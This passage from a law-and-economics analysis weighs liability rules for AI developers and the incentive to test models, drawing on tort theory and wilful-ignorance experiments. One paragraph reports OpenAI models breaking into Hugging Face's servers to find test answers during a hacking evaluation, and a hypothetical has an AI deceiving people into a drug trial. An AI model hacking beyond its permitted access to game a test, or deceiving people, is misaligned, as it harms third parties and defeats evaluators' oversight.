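If the developer releases without testing, the expected harm is 10% of $2bn, or $200m. If it tests, it spends $20m for certain and has a one-in-ten chance of needing the $300m fix, for an average of $50m. Testing therefore saves society $150m on average. Applying the fix without testing would be wasteful, because it would cost $300m to avoid an expected harm of $200m. Testing is valuable because the developer can then apply the fix only when it is needed.

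Under a knowing-hazard rule, a developer that hasn't tested its model pays nothing, because it knows of no hazard. Testing would cost it $50m on average, so it does not test. Even a free test would cost it $30m on average, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the test would reveal a hazard, and the developer would then have to spend $300m or release a model it knows to be dangerous. The developer would therefore decline free, voluntary testing from a government laboratory.

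Under an inquiry standard, a developer that skips testing can lose in court. Victims won't always succeed, since they have to trace the harm to the model, sue, and persuade a court that a reasonable firm would have tested. If the chance that all of this happens is *q*, skipping the test costs the developer *q* times $200m on average, so it tests if *q* is above 25%.

That result assumes that courts can tell a real test from an empty one. Suppose instead that they accept any test as proof of reasonable care, and that the developer can buy an empty test for $20m. The empty test is $30m cheaper on average than the real one because it never finds a hazard to fix. The developer buys it once *q* exceeds 10%. The public still faces $200m of expected harm, and the $20m the developer spends is all process cost. If the empty test is a $2m report, the threshold falls to 1%.

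The developer's wealth also matters. If it has only $400m, it can lose no more than that, so skipping the test costs it at most $40m on average. It will not spend $50m on testing even if victims are certain to win.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost if it skips the test | Cheapest alternative | What it does | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing-hazard rule | $0 | $50m | Skips | $200m |
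| Inquiry standard, *q* = 20% | $40m | $50m | Skips | $200m |
| Inquiry standard, *q* = 50% | $100m | $50m | Tests and fixes | $50m |
| Same, but courts accept any test | $100m | $20m | Buys an empty test | $220m |
| Inquiry standard, *q* = 100%, assets of $400m | $40m | $50m | Skips | $200m |

The worst outcome in the last column comes from a duty that courts enforce often but check badly.

### What the firm knew and what it should have known

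Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed a firm that can learn how dangerous its activity is before deciding how much care to take. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise the result that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information. Negligence may or may not, depending on whether courts examine the firm's decision to become informed as well as its level of care.

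Suppose that, in the example, a court asks only whether the developer acted reasonably given the information it had. The developer believed there was a 10% chance of a hazard, so the expected harm was $200m. Under the Learned Hand formula, it was reasonable to release the model without a $300m fix, and the developer wins. It would have lost if it had run the test, found the hazard and released the model anyway. This version of negligence therefore has the same effect as a knowing-hazard rule, even though the court applies a reasonableness standard.

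Now suppose the court asks what information the developer should have held. The test cost $20m and would have avoided $170m of expected loss, which is 10% of the difference between the $2bn harm and the $300m fix. Skipping it was negligent, so the developer is liable for the $2bn. A developer that expects courts to reason like this will usually test.

A court could also ask only whether the developer fixed the hazard, regardless of what the developer knew or could have found out. This rule would be close to strict liability: because the fix cost less than the harm it would have prevented, any developer that released the hazard would be liable, even one whose good test had missed it.

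A negligence rule can also lead firms to investigate too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe an argument by Kaplow and Shavell (1992) that a firm escapes liability if it meets the standard of care, so information that helps it do so can be worth more to the firm than to society. The empty test is the extreme case of this problem. A less extreme case is a $20m test that catches only 5% of hazards. It avoids $8.5m of expected loss, so society would be better off without it. But if running it satisfies the court, and *q* is otherwise 50%, the developer saves nearly $80m by buying it.

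### Tests that miss hazards

A $20m test that catches a share *s* of hazards avoids $170m times *s* of expected loss, so it is worth buying if *s* exceeds about 12%. A developer that always pays for the harm it causes would make the same decision, but one that pays only half the time would buy the test only if it catches at least 29% of hazards.

Strict liability and negligence differ most in how they affect the choice between tests. For example, two tests might each cost $20m, with one catching 20% of hazards and the other 80%.

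| | Test that catches 20% | Test that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected cost under strict liability | $186m | $84m |
| Developer's expected cost under negligence, if either test satisfies the court | $26m | $44m |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for every hazard it misses, so it would pay up to $102m extra for the better test. Under a negligence rule that treats both tests as adequate, the better test costs the developer $18m more because it finds more hazards that the developer must then fix. The developer therefore has no reason to improve on the accepted test and some reason to hope that others don't improve on it either.

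Courts can remove this problem if they know enough to require the better test. They usually learn about tests from industry practice, so a test nobody has adopted yet is unlikely to become the standard. The customary standard that Choi thinks may suit AI has this economic drawback.

Strict liability also raises the chance of payment, because victims don't have to prove fault. Suppose victims can trace the harm and sue 40% of the time, and courts find negligence in half of those cases. Then *q* is 20% under the inquiry standard, so the developer skips the perfect test, but 40% under strict liability, so the developer runs it.

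### Uncertain standards

Developers rarely know in advance how much testing a court will demand. Richard Craswell and John Calfee (1986) modelled negligence with an uncertain standard of care. Daughety and Reinganum explain in their survey, *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2010), that this uncertainty makes negligence resemble strict liability. However much the firm tests, a court may find the testing inadequate, so the firm still bears part of the expected harm.

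Craswell and Calfee found that uncertainty can lead a firm to take too little care when it expects to escape liability often enough, as the developer does when *q* is below 25%. It can also lead the firm to take too much care when extra precautions sharply reduce its chance of losing in court.

To illustrate the second effect, suppose that the developer's first test catches 80% of hazards, and that if one slips through, the developer has a 70% chance of losing the resulting case. A second test, also costing $20m, would catch a quarter of the hazards the first missed. It would avoid only $8.5m of expected loss, so society would be better off without it. But if having run two tests cuts the chance of losing to 10%, the second test reduces the developer's own expected costs by $3.5m, so the developer runs it.

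Hochul and Ng raised versions of this concern when they complained that AI bills were too vague. The model partly supports them, but vagueness leads to excess caution only when a developer expects to face a court or regulator. If a developer thinks harm will be hard to trace, a vague duty mostly reduces the pressure to test. A precise duty has its own drawback, because developers can more easily satisfy a precise list with token tests.

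### When looking creates evidence

In the calculations so far, testing either reduces the developer's chance of losing in court or leaves it unchanged. But an investigation also leaves records that victims can use.

Jennifer Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed this problem for crimes by employees. A company that polices its staff deters some crimes but makes the remaining ones, for which it is liable, easier for prosecutors to detect. If the second effect is larger, a tougher penalty can lead the company to police its staff less.

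The same can happen with a model. Suppose a $20m monitoring system catches half of all hazards before they do harm, but its logs make it easier for victims of the hazards it misses to prove what happened. Without the system, victims suffer $200m of harm on average and recover damages 40% of the time, which costs the developer an average of $80m. With it, the developer pays $35m for monitoring and fixes, plus damages for the hazards the system misses. If victims still recovered 40% of the time, the total would be $75m and the developer would install the system. If the logs raise their chances to 80%, the total is $115m and it won't. In this example, any rise of more than five percentage points is enough to deter the developer from installing a system that would save society $65m.

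One remedy is to reduce damages for firms that investigate. If the monitored developer paid only half the damages, its expected cost would fall back to $75m and it would install the system. Arlen and Reinier Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, favoured a high default penalty with reductions for firms that monitor themselves, report what they find and cooperate. Texas's defence for AI developers that discover their own violations follows the same logic.

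A duty to disclose can discourage testing in much the same way. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2012) compares firms that must disclose what they learn about their products with firms that may stay silent. For any given amount of information, mandatory disclosure is better because buyers can use the information. But firms that may stay silent have more reason to test, because they can advertise good results and withhold bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that voluntary disclosure could therefore be better overall when firms face no liability or only negligence liability. Under strict liability the two rules have the same effect, since the firm pays for the harm whatever its customers know.

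Suppose our developer faces no liability, a clean result would bring it $40m of extra sales, and publishing a bad result would cost it $300m. If it can keep a bad result secret, testing has an expected profit of $16m, so it tests. If it must publish any result, testing has an expected loss of $14m, so it doesn't test.

This argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker when the victims did not buy the product. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers can use the information to choose a safer product or take more care. A person injured by a cyberattack or an epidemic made no such choice, and a bad result that the developer keeps to itself protects them only if the developer acts on it. Daughety and Reinganum describe an idealised market in which informed buyers deduct expected harm from the price they will pay, so the seller takes the right amount of care even without liability. This conclusion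 requires the people at risk to be the buyers.

The discouraging effect also depends on testing being optional. A developer that has to run a test cannot avoid a bad result by not looking, so a duty to publish the result does not discourage testing. Under California's Act, developers write their own frameworks, so they can respond to the reporting duty by promising to look for fewer risks.

### Firms that cannot pay

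Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full harm it causes. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treats this problem together with the chance of escaping a lawsuit. In his model, a firm spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. If an accident happens, it does harm *h*. Society wants the firm to minimise

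*x* + *p(x)* · *h*

But victims sue only with probability *q*, and the firm has only *y* in assets, so the firm instead minimises

*x* + *p(x)* · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, reduced by the chance that nobody sues. The firm therefore takes exactly the care that would be ideal if the harm were only that large. A developer that could do $2bn of harm but expects victims to recover 20% of the time acts as though the harm were $400m. If the harm were really $400m, skipping the test would be correct, since testing and fixing would cost $50m on average to prevent $40m of expected harm.

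In the example, the developer tests only if *q*, its chance of losing in court, multiplied by the smaller of $2bn and its assets is more than $500m. If it has assets of $1bn, *q* must be above 50%. If it has less than $500m, it won't test even if it is certain to lose in court.

A regulator can avoid both weaknesses by requiring the test directly. But in Shavell's model the regulator does not know how much harm each firm might do, so it has to set a single standard suited to the average firm. The safest firms then take too much care and the most dangerous take too little. In the example, the test is worth its cost only for hazards that could do more than $500m of harm, but a uniform duty would also impose it on developers whose hazards fall below that level. The laws described above try to reduce this waste by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue, though computing power is only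 a rough guide to danger.

Shavell concludes that it is usually best to combine liability with regulation, and to set the regulatory standard lower than if regulation were used alone. Liability then leads the more dangerous firms to exceed the minimum. If firms are poor enough, or unlikely enough to be sued, liability adds nothing to regulation. Regulation has a further advantage if the government knows something about a risk that firms do not, since a firm that underestimates a danger will take too little care even if it expects to pay in full for any harm.

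Fines for skipping a test have another advantage over damages. The developer owes damages only if the model has the hazard, which is one case in ten, but it can be fined for not testing either way. With a $300m fine and a one-in-five chance of being caught, skipping the test costs $60m on average. That is enough to make even the developer with $400m run the test, which no award of damages could do. California's maximum fine is far too small to change the decision by itself. Fines also don't solve the problem of empty tests, because the regulator still has to judge whether the developer really looked.

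Most firms insure against lawsuits, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that insurance can make ignorance attractive to a cautious firm even when information is free. A firm that investigates risks learning that it is dangerous and faces high costs. It can avoid that risk by staying uninformed and buying full cover.

Suppose that *q* is 30%. An insurer that sets its premium equal to the untested developer's expected damages would charge $60m. Testing costs less on average, at $50m, but carries a one-in-ten chance of a $320m bill. A developer that dislikes risk may prefer the certain $60m. If the insurer charged tested and untested developers the same premium, even a developer indifferent to risk would have no reason to test. Insurance therefore encourages testing only if insurers check for it and set their prices accordingly.

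### The dispute over AI developers

Two American law professors disagree about what these incentives imply for AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale co-wrote the 2024 article on tort law, the law of civil claims for injury, cited in earlier sections. Gabriel Weil, a critic of Illinois's SB 3444, favours strict liability.

Ramakrishnan has changed his views more than once. In May 2024 he, van der Merwe and Anderljung called tort law's role important but "subsidiary", and said they would probably prefer regulation if forced to choose. That September he gave liability a larger role in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, arguing that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that these capabilities are now emerging and that developers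 must have a legal duty to investigate risks, with independent parties empowered to check that they do so competently. He still thinks negligence is the best form of tort liability for AI, but he no longer thinks liability can be the main way to regulate it.

His main reason is that any rule making firms pay for harm gives them some incentive not to look for it. A developer can show a court its test records as proof of care, but the same records can help victims show that the model caused their injury and that the developer knew of the danger. Knowing of the danger can also expose the developer to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Lawyers have seen this pattern in litigation over toxic substances.

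Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI. Regulators usually require tests or reports from makers of other dangerous products, but American AI developers face little of this. Society also depends heavily on the developers to discover the risks, because most of the expertise is inside their companies. He accepts that it would be wrong to assume developers act only from self-interest, but sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

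#### Would strict liability remove the incentive?

In the example, a developer that stays ignorant gains $50m under the knowing-hazard rule but loses $150m under strict liability. Ramakrishnan gives two reasons why strict liability is still at best a partial solution.

The first is that knowing about a danger could still increase what a developer has to pay. Even under strict liability, evidence that a developer ignored a danger can bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. For example, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, would make frontier developers strictly liable while leaving existing negligence claims in place. Victims could therefore still sue over what a developer knew.

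His second reason is that a developer is hurt more by proof that its model caused an injury under strict liability, where it can't defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run the model, or to keep the model on its own servers and log how people use it. If criminals use the model in a cyberattack, the logs will make it easier for victims to trace the attack to the model. Suppose victims could trace 60% of attacks to the logged model and 10% to the published one. With $200m of expected harm either way, publishing the weights would save the developer $100m in expected damages under strict liability. Under negligence the developer would save something too, but a court might hold that publishing a dangerous model was itself careless.

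Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, had already given a different reason for preferring strict liability. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so the most valuable precautions may be ones that no company has invented. Negligence requires only established precautions, while strict liability rewards a developer for discovering better ones. The comparison of the 20% and 80% tests supports him, because if the 20% test is the accepted practice, only the strictly liable developer will pay for a better one. Weil also argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they would not have to decide how much testing is reasonable in a highly technical field.

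Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. Strict liability gives a developer more reason to find and fix hazards, but also more reason to keep its part in any remaining harm untraceable. Which effect is larger depends on how much control the developer has over the evidence. A company that runs its model on its own servers and must keep logs can hide little, so strict liability would work relatively well there, but the case is harder when the model's weights are published.

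#### Can a court call the release itself negligent?

Weil's other main objection is that courts applying negligence look at how a firm carried out an activity and seldom at whether it should have done it at all. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who runs someone over. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. If the most dangerous decision is releasing a poorly understood model, Weil argues, a developer that performed the standard tests will probably escape liability. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so the developer omitted no precaution that a court could identify.

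Ramakrishnan replies that courts can and do treat the decision to go ahead as negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Social custom excuses an unnecessary drive but not the release of an AI system that might behave dangerously. He found no AI case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable care, and OpenAI told a California court that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages by pleading that the danger was beyond its control.

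He is probably right about egregious cases, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. *Lance* helps less when a developer has not looked for risks, because its rule depends on what the company knew or should have known. A developer without test results will dispute that it should have known, and the court must again decide how much investigation was reasonable.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about proving that a missing test led to an injury. A victim must normally show that the test would have prevented the harm, which Weil considers too difficult with systems as opaque as AI models. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For instance, when a company fails to warn customers of a danger, some courts presume that the customers would have followed a warning. A similar presumption about missing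 tests would help victims, but it would be a new application of the idea.

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI identified itself and can afford to pay, but Weil thinks Hugging Face would struggle to prove fault, because reasonable care in testing a frontier model is ill-defined and OpenAI holds the evidence.

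Ramakrishnan would address this within negligence law. If a model malfunctions in a clearly unacceptable way, a jury could infer that the developer was negligent without further proof. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. Either version would raise *q* for the most obvious failures while still rewarding a developer that can show it tested well.

In the Hugging Face incident, the investigation itself caused the harm, which also raises a problem for strict liability that neither side's models include. A developer that must pay for every accident during testing has a strong reason to contain its tests, but also a reason to run fewer dangerous ones. A negligence rule would not hold a developer liable if its containment was reasonable, so it would discourage careful testing less.

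#### Catastrophes

The disagreement matters most for disasters that no company could pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to be careful, because choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that it acted reasonably and save the company.

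The same thing happens on a smaller scale if the developer has $600m and its test catches half of all hazards. Under strict liability, it would spend $65m on average if it tested, including damages for hazards the test missed, and $60m if it didn't, so it doesn't test. Under negligence, if the court accepts testing as sufficient care, the developer's average spending with testing falls to $35m, so it tests.

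However, another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows that negligence liability helps only to a limited extent. A developer with $5bn in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200bn of harm. It can spend $10m to cut the risk to 1%, $50m to cut it to 0.5%, or $200m to cut it to 0.1%. He says that negligence gives it a significant incentive to choose one of the two stronger options. That is true of the $50m option if courts accept it as reasonable, because the developer's expected cost would be $50m, compared with $60m for the cheapest option. But a developer concerned only with its own expected costs would never choose the $200m option, even if that guaranteed it would win in court. The $200m option would be better for society, since the extra $150m would avoid $800m of expected harm.

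Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the problem remains severe under negligence. He adds that liability can make matters worse after a first disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt when the case ends has little left to lose, and may take larger risks to try to earn enough to survive.

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages for near misses. In one example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages total $10m. If the court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, that risk has an expected cost of $2bn, so each victim would receive another $20m in punitive damages.

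Existing law makes such an award difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and judges are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. This award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil says that state courts or legislatures could change both rules. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous models, so that an insurer would have to agree to cover a model before its release.

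Removing the recklessness requirement would answer part of Ramakrishnan's objection, because a developer's knowledge would no longer trigger the punitive award. But the size of the award would depend on the estimated risk of catastrophe, and the best evidence for that estimate would often be the developer's own evaluations. A developer could therefore reduce its liability by not measuring the risk, unless courts presumed that an unmeasured risk was high.

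Near misses must also be common enough. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum that insurance could pay. With only ten, they can cover harms up to ten times that sum, which is too little for the worst cases. If near misses prove rare, he accepts that governments may need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

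#### Extra damages for not looking

Ramakrishnan suggests ways legislatures could change liability. A developer that negligently injured someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident, or to hire competent, independent investigators to look periodically for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. A developer could also owe more damages for omitting a specific precaution that a comparable rival was using.

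In the example, if *q* is 15%, skipping the test costs the developer $30m on average, so damages would have to be at least 1.7 times the harm for testing to be cheaper. If *q* is 5%, they would have to be five times the harm. No multiple would work for the developer with $400m, because it cannot pay even damages equal to the harm. Personal liability could still influence its directors, who would otherwise lose only their jobs and shares.

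Extra damages also apply only after an injury and a successful lawsuit. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would adequately counteract the incentives that liability creates, so he wants regulation as well. Weil argues against regulation on the grounds that officials know less about frontier AI than developers do and would write some rules too strictly and others too loosely. Weil also expects developers who face full liability to adopt the worthwhile rules voluntarily. That expectation is least reliable when developers are judgment-proof or hard to trace, the two conditions under which Shavell's model favours regulation.

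## Experiments on avoiding information and on juries that punish risk analysis

The economic models assume that a developer will avoid information if having it would cost it money. Researchers have tested a simpler version of that idea by letting people skip free information about whether they are about to hurt someone. In other experiments, researchers have asked mock jurors how they would treat a company that weighed a danger against the cost of removing it and sold the product anyway.

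### A free button

In an experiment published by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang in 2007, a participant called the dictator chose how to pay themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the partner $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When dictators could see all four amounts, 74% chose B, giving up $1 to give the partner $4 more.

Other dictators could not see what the partner would get unless they clicked a button, which was free. A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid $5, but there was an even chance that the partner's payments were swapped, so that A paid the partner $5 and B paid $1. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) reports that 44% of dictators did not click, and that 86% of those who stayed ignorant took the $6.

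A dictator who didn't click the button could not help the partner by choosing B, because either option paid the partner $3 on average. Taking the extra dollar was therefore reasonable given what the dictator knew, and the selfish decision was not to click. Clicking and then choosing generously would have raised the partner's average payment to $5 and cost the dictator 50 cents on average. A court that judges developers only by the information they held would excuse the dictator, but a court applying the inquiry standard would also consider the decision not to click.

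Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are generous because they feel they have to be, and take an excuse when they find one. Spiekermann raises the possibility that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when the harm is certain. A legal duty to investigate might change the minds of people who sincerely think it is fair to ignore uncertain harms, but people who want an excuse will probably look for another one, such as a test that finds nothing.

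### How robust the result is

The original comparison between informed dictators and dictators who could avoid information involved only 35 people. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, also suspected that some participants had not bothered to click or had not wanted to wait. They recruited 54 students and replaced the button with two folders, one of which revealed the partner's payments, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. Nobody else, including the experimenters, could tell what each dictator had chosen, yet 53% of the dictators still chose not to know.

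*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 213 participants in Pittsburgh, with a local children's hospital as the partner. Each person made the choice both with and without the chance to avoid information. The effect was almost the same size as in 2007. When the team repeatedly drew samples as small as the original from their data, the results were often not statistically significant, so the first experiment was somewhat lucky to detect a real effect.

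*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 56 comparisons of this kind, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information, and the share of generous choices was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid it than when everyone had it. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* puts the shares at 39% with the option of ignorance and 55% without it.

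| Experiment | Selfish choices when the harm was plain | Selfish choices when people could avoid knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues, 35 people | 26% | 63% |
| Larson and Capra, 54 students in pairs | 22% | 78% |
| Ahumada and colleagues, 213 people | 17% | 55% |
| Vu and colleagues, 6,531 people | 45% | 61% |

The last row gives a rough estimate of what requiring people to learn about the harm could achieve. Informing everyone would have prevented only about a quarter of the selfish choices, because 45% of people chose selfishly even when they could see the harm. Similarly, a law that required developers to test but let them release regardless of the results would affect only developers whose decisions depend on those results.

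That group could be small. In *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers*, Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues (2024) had 1,370 people play a different game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Responders could find out for free whether their offer was unfair, and 53% chose not to. Those who stayed ignorant rejected 6% of offers, while those who looked rejected 39% of unfair offers. Together they rejected 21%, which was not significantly different from the rate among people who were told whether their offer was unfair. Offer and colleagues think the people who look for unfairness are the ones who would punish it. If developers behave the same way, and only those willing to fix a hazard test for it, a duty to test would change few releases unless the law also required a response. In the dictator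 game, however, information did change many people's choices.

### What makes people look

Avoidance varies widely with the setting. In a review of this research, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found rates from 16% to 73% in 14 studies, with a median of 44%. Some researchers have found no effect, including in Norway. Some of the ignorance is accidental, because participants are inattentive or don't think the problem through.

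Cost is one of the better understood influences on whether people avoid information. They avoid it less when it is cheaper to get and when acting fairly on it would cost them less. The second finding fits the developer that declined a free test to avoid facing a $300m fix. Time pressure makes ignorance more common, which is a reason to worry about companies racing to release models before their rivals.

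In *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* (2019), small payments for looking at information reduced ignorance by more than 30 percentage points, while messages about social norms made no significant difference. Grossman and Hua cite other experiments in which information about what people do or approve of did reduce ignorance. The evidence is therefore mixed for measures like a voluntary pledge to test, and more consistent for payments and penalties.

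Participants were also far less likely to stay ignorant when they saw the information unless they opted out than when they had to ask for it. Pre-release testing that runs automatically unless a manager cancels it in writing would use the same tendency to accept the default.

A rule can also discourage people from looking for information. Hoeft, of Humboldt University in Berlin, reports an online version of the dictator game in which some participants received an authoritative rule about what to do. They followed it, regardless of its content, without searching for information that participants without a rule considered important. This supports the worry that a firm with a list of required steps will do only those steps. However, the experiment did not include a rule that ordered people to search, as a duty to investigate would.

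### Whether ignorance reduces punishment

Nobody could punish the dictators in Dana and colleagues' experiment. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) added a third person who saw the dictator's decision and the resulting payments and could then punish the dictator.

When the partner was treated unfairly, the third person punished dictators less if they had not looked than if they had looked and brought about the same result. When the outcome was not unfair, the third person punished dictators more if they had not looked than if they had.

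The punishment that observers gave the ignorant dictator falls between what the competing legal rules for AI would impose. Under a knowing-hazard rule the dictator would not be liable, and under a strict inquiry standard ignorance would not reduce liability. Observers also punished when nobody had suffered, and only a regulator could do the same, by fining a developer for skipping a required test.

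The discount should worry legislators because it applies in the cases that reach court. But the informed dictators in this experiment knew exactly what their choice would do to the partner. A developer that tests a model usually learns only that harm is more or less likely, and may have a good reason to accept a small risk. Viscusi's mock-jury research is closer to that situation.

### Jurors and the company that weighed cost against lives

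*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) reports a study in which almost 500 people eligible for jury service each judged a company after a car accident. Viscusi varied whether the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the injuries it would prevent, and how. In some versions, the company followed the procedures of government agencies and put a higher value on saving a life.

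A sound analysis of this sort resembles the comparison Learned Hand asked for in negligence cases. Viscusi argues that if the analysis shows an improvement was not worth its cost, it should defeat a negligence claim as well as a claim for punitive damages. The mock jurors did not treat it that way. One summary of the study states that analysing the trade-off made punitive awards more frequent. The abstract of *Corporate Risk Analysis* at Vanderbilt University reports only that even sound analyses did not make such awards less likely.

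Jurors also used the value that the company had placed on a life as a starting point for the penalty, so a higher value led to a larger penalty. A company that values a life at $6m has more reason to install safety devices than one that values it at $3m, yet it gives the jury a higher starting point.

Viscusi sees the same reaction in real trials. In 1994 a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Dodge Caravan opened in a collision, and a jury later awarded $250m in punitive damages against Chrysler. The company had considered a better latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, but thought the defect posed no significant risk. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child and overlook how unlikely the accident was.

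The Chrysler verdict is weaker evidence that juries punish risk analysis than it seems. Fitting the latch to a million vans would have cost $600,000, so preventing a single death would have justified the expense if a life is valued at more than that. Jurors could therefore have blamed Chrysler for a bad decision without holding the analysis against it. Viscusi's experiment is more useful because he could vary the analysis while keeping the accident the same.

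#### Objections to the mock-jury evidence

In the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review*, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* described the result as unsurprising after the public outcry over Ford's cost-benefit analysis of its Pinto car. Other scholars doubted that mock-jury experiments justify changing the law. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticised an earlier article in which Reid Hastie and Viscusi argued that jurors set punitive damages badly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Hastie and Viscusi published a reply. If they are right about hindsight, an inquiry standard is harsher in practice than its wording suggests, because the need for a test that a developer skipped will look more obvious to jurors after the injury.

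Viscusi's participants answered individually, whereas real jurors deliberate, but deliberation may not help. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book by Viscusi and four co-authors that covers some twenty experiments. One of the book's findings that Feigenson lists is that groups make larger and more variable awards than individuals.

Multinational Monitor (1999) reported that Exxon paid Viscusi in 1998 to study punitive damages, while the company was fighting a $5bn punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. That does not establish that Exxon paid for the mock-jury study, but the finding was useful to companies in Exxon's position and should be replicated by researchers without Exxon funding.

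### A developer with a risk estimate on file

Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly and estimates that it has a 1% chance of doing $2bn of harm, and that preventing the harm would cost $300m (the figures are invented). The expected harm is only $20m, so releasing the model is reasonable under Hand's test. If the harm then happens, the victims' lawyers can show jurors a document in which the company compared the expected harm with the cost of preventing it and chose to release the model. If that document adds a 50% chance of punitive damages equal to the compensation, it raises the developer's expected liability by $10m. A rival that never estimated the risk would have no such document for lawyers to show jurors.

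This discourages voluntary testing, and monitoring logs can do the same. But if all developers have to test and keep records, they can avoid the jurors' anger only by reducing the risk before release. Some would probably delay models whose remaining risk was worth accepting. For dangers that could kill many people, unnecessary delay is better than failing to investigate.

Legislators could also let someone other than a jury set the penalty. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi compared jury-eligible citizens with state judges and found that the judges made fewer errors about risk and damages. The citizens did worst on unlikely accidents with very large losses, which is how most people describe an AI catastrophe. Better jury instructions may not be enough. Viscusi (2002) tested model jury instructions and found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to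 follow them, although the size of their awards depended on how the company presented its analysis at trial.

The experiments provide less guidance about a developer that tests honestly and misses the hazard. Bartling and colleagues' informed dictators knew the harm they were causing, and Viscusi's companies had weighed a danger they had already identified. A developer whose tests found no hazard has not accepted a known danger, so jurors may well treat it more leniently. This case matters most for deciding whether testing is legally safe, since tests of AI models often miss hazards.

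### From students to companies

The dictators had only a dollar at stake, and their button always gave the right answer, whereas a developer's test may cost millions and still miss the hazard. The higher stakes probably make avoidance more tempting, since people in the experiments avoided information more when acting on it was expensive. But a company employs people to look for problems. An individual who doesn't want to know can just not press the button, while a manager has to stop a safety team from testing or ignore what it finds.

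A large organisation may stay ignorant of a risk because the staff who see a warning do not decide on the release, or because lawyers advise colleagues not to put their doubts in writing. But lawyers may also recommend more testing, and journalists, insurers and regulators may ask for the results. The dictators in the experiments decided without any of these influences, so the 40% average is a poor estimate of how many AI companies would skip a test. The experiments are better evidence that many people will avoid inconvenient facts even when no court could punish them for knowing.

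Most participants in the dictator games were students or online workers, and those in Viscusi's experiments were members of the public and judges. None of the experiments described here involved managers or AI engineers deciding whether to test a product. None varied the liability rule, so they cannot show whether people investigate more thoroughly under strict liability than under negligence.

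## Chemicals and consumer products: duties to report known hazards and duties to test

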